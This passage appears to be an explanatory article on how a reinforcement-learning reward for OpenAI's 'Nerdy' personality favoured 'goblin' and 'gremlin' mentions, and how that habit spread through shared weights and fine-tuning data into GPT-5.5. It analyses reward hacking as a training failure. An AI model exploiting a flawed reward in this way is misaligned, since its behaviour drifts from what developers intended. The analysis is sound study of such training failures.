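The prompt alone didn't explain this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses produced during reinforcement learning that contained creature words with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with "goblin" or "gremlin". The company says only that it used reinforcement learning, so this is not a documented case of GRPO, but any method that favours higher-scoring samples could have the same effect.

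Developers had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit spread:

1. The reward favoured a playful style.
2. Some of the playful responses contained creature metaphors, and these tended to score higher than the rest.
3. Training made the metaphors more common. Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt, because one network writes both kinds.
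4. Some of the model's responses became examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on those examples made the model still more likely to use the words, including in conversations that had nothing to do with the Nerdy personality.

A KL penalty would not necessarily stop this loop. If the reference model was copied after supervised fine-tuning on examples that already contained goblins, a response with a goblin does not depart from the reference model. The penalty would also make it harder to train the habit away later.

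The evidence is strong for the first three steps and less complete for the last two. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, and OpenAI found many creature words in its fine-tuning data. Both findings fit the loop, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the reward.

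OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. The search for these words also turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's Codex prompt to suppress mentions of creatures. The model still has the tendency, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references.
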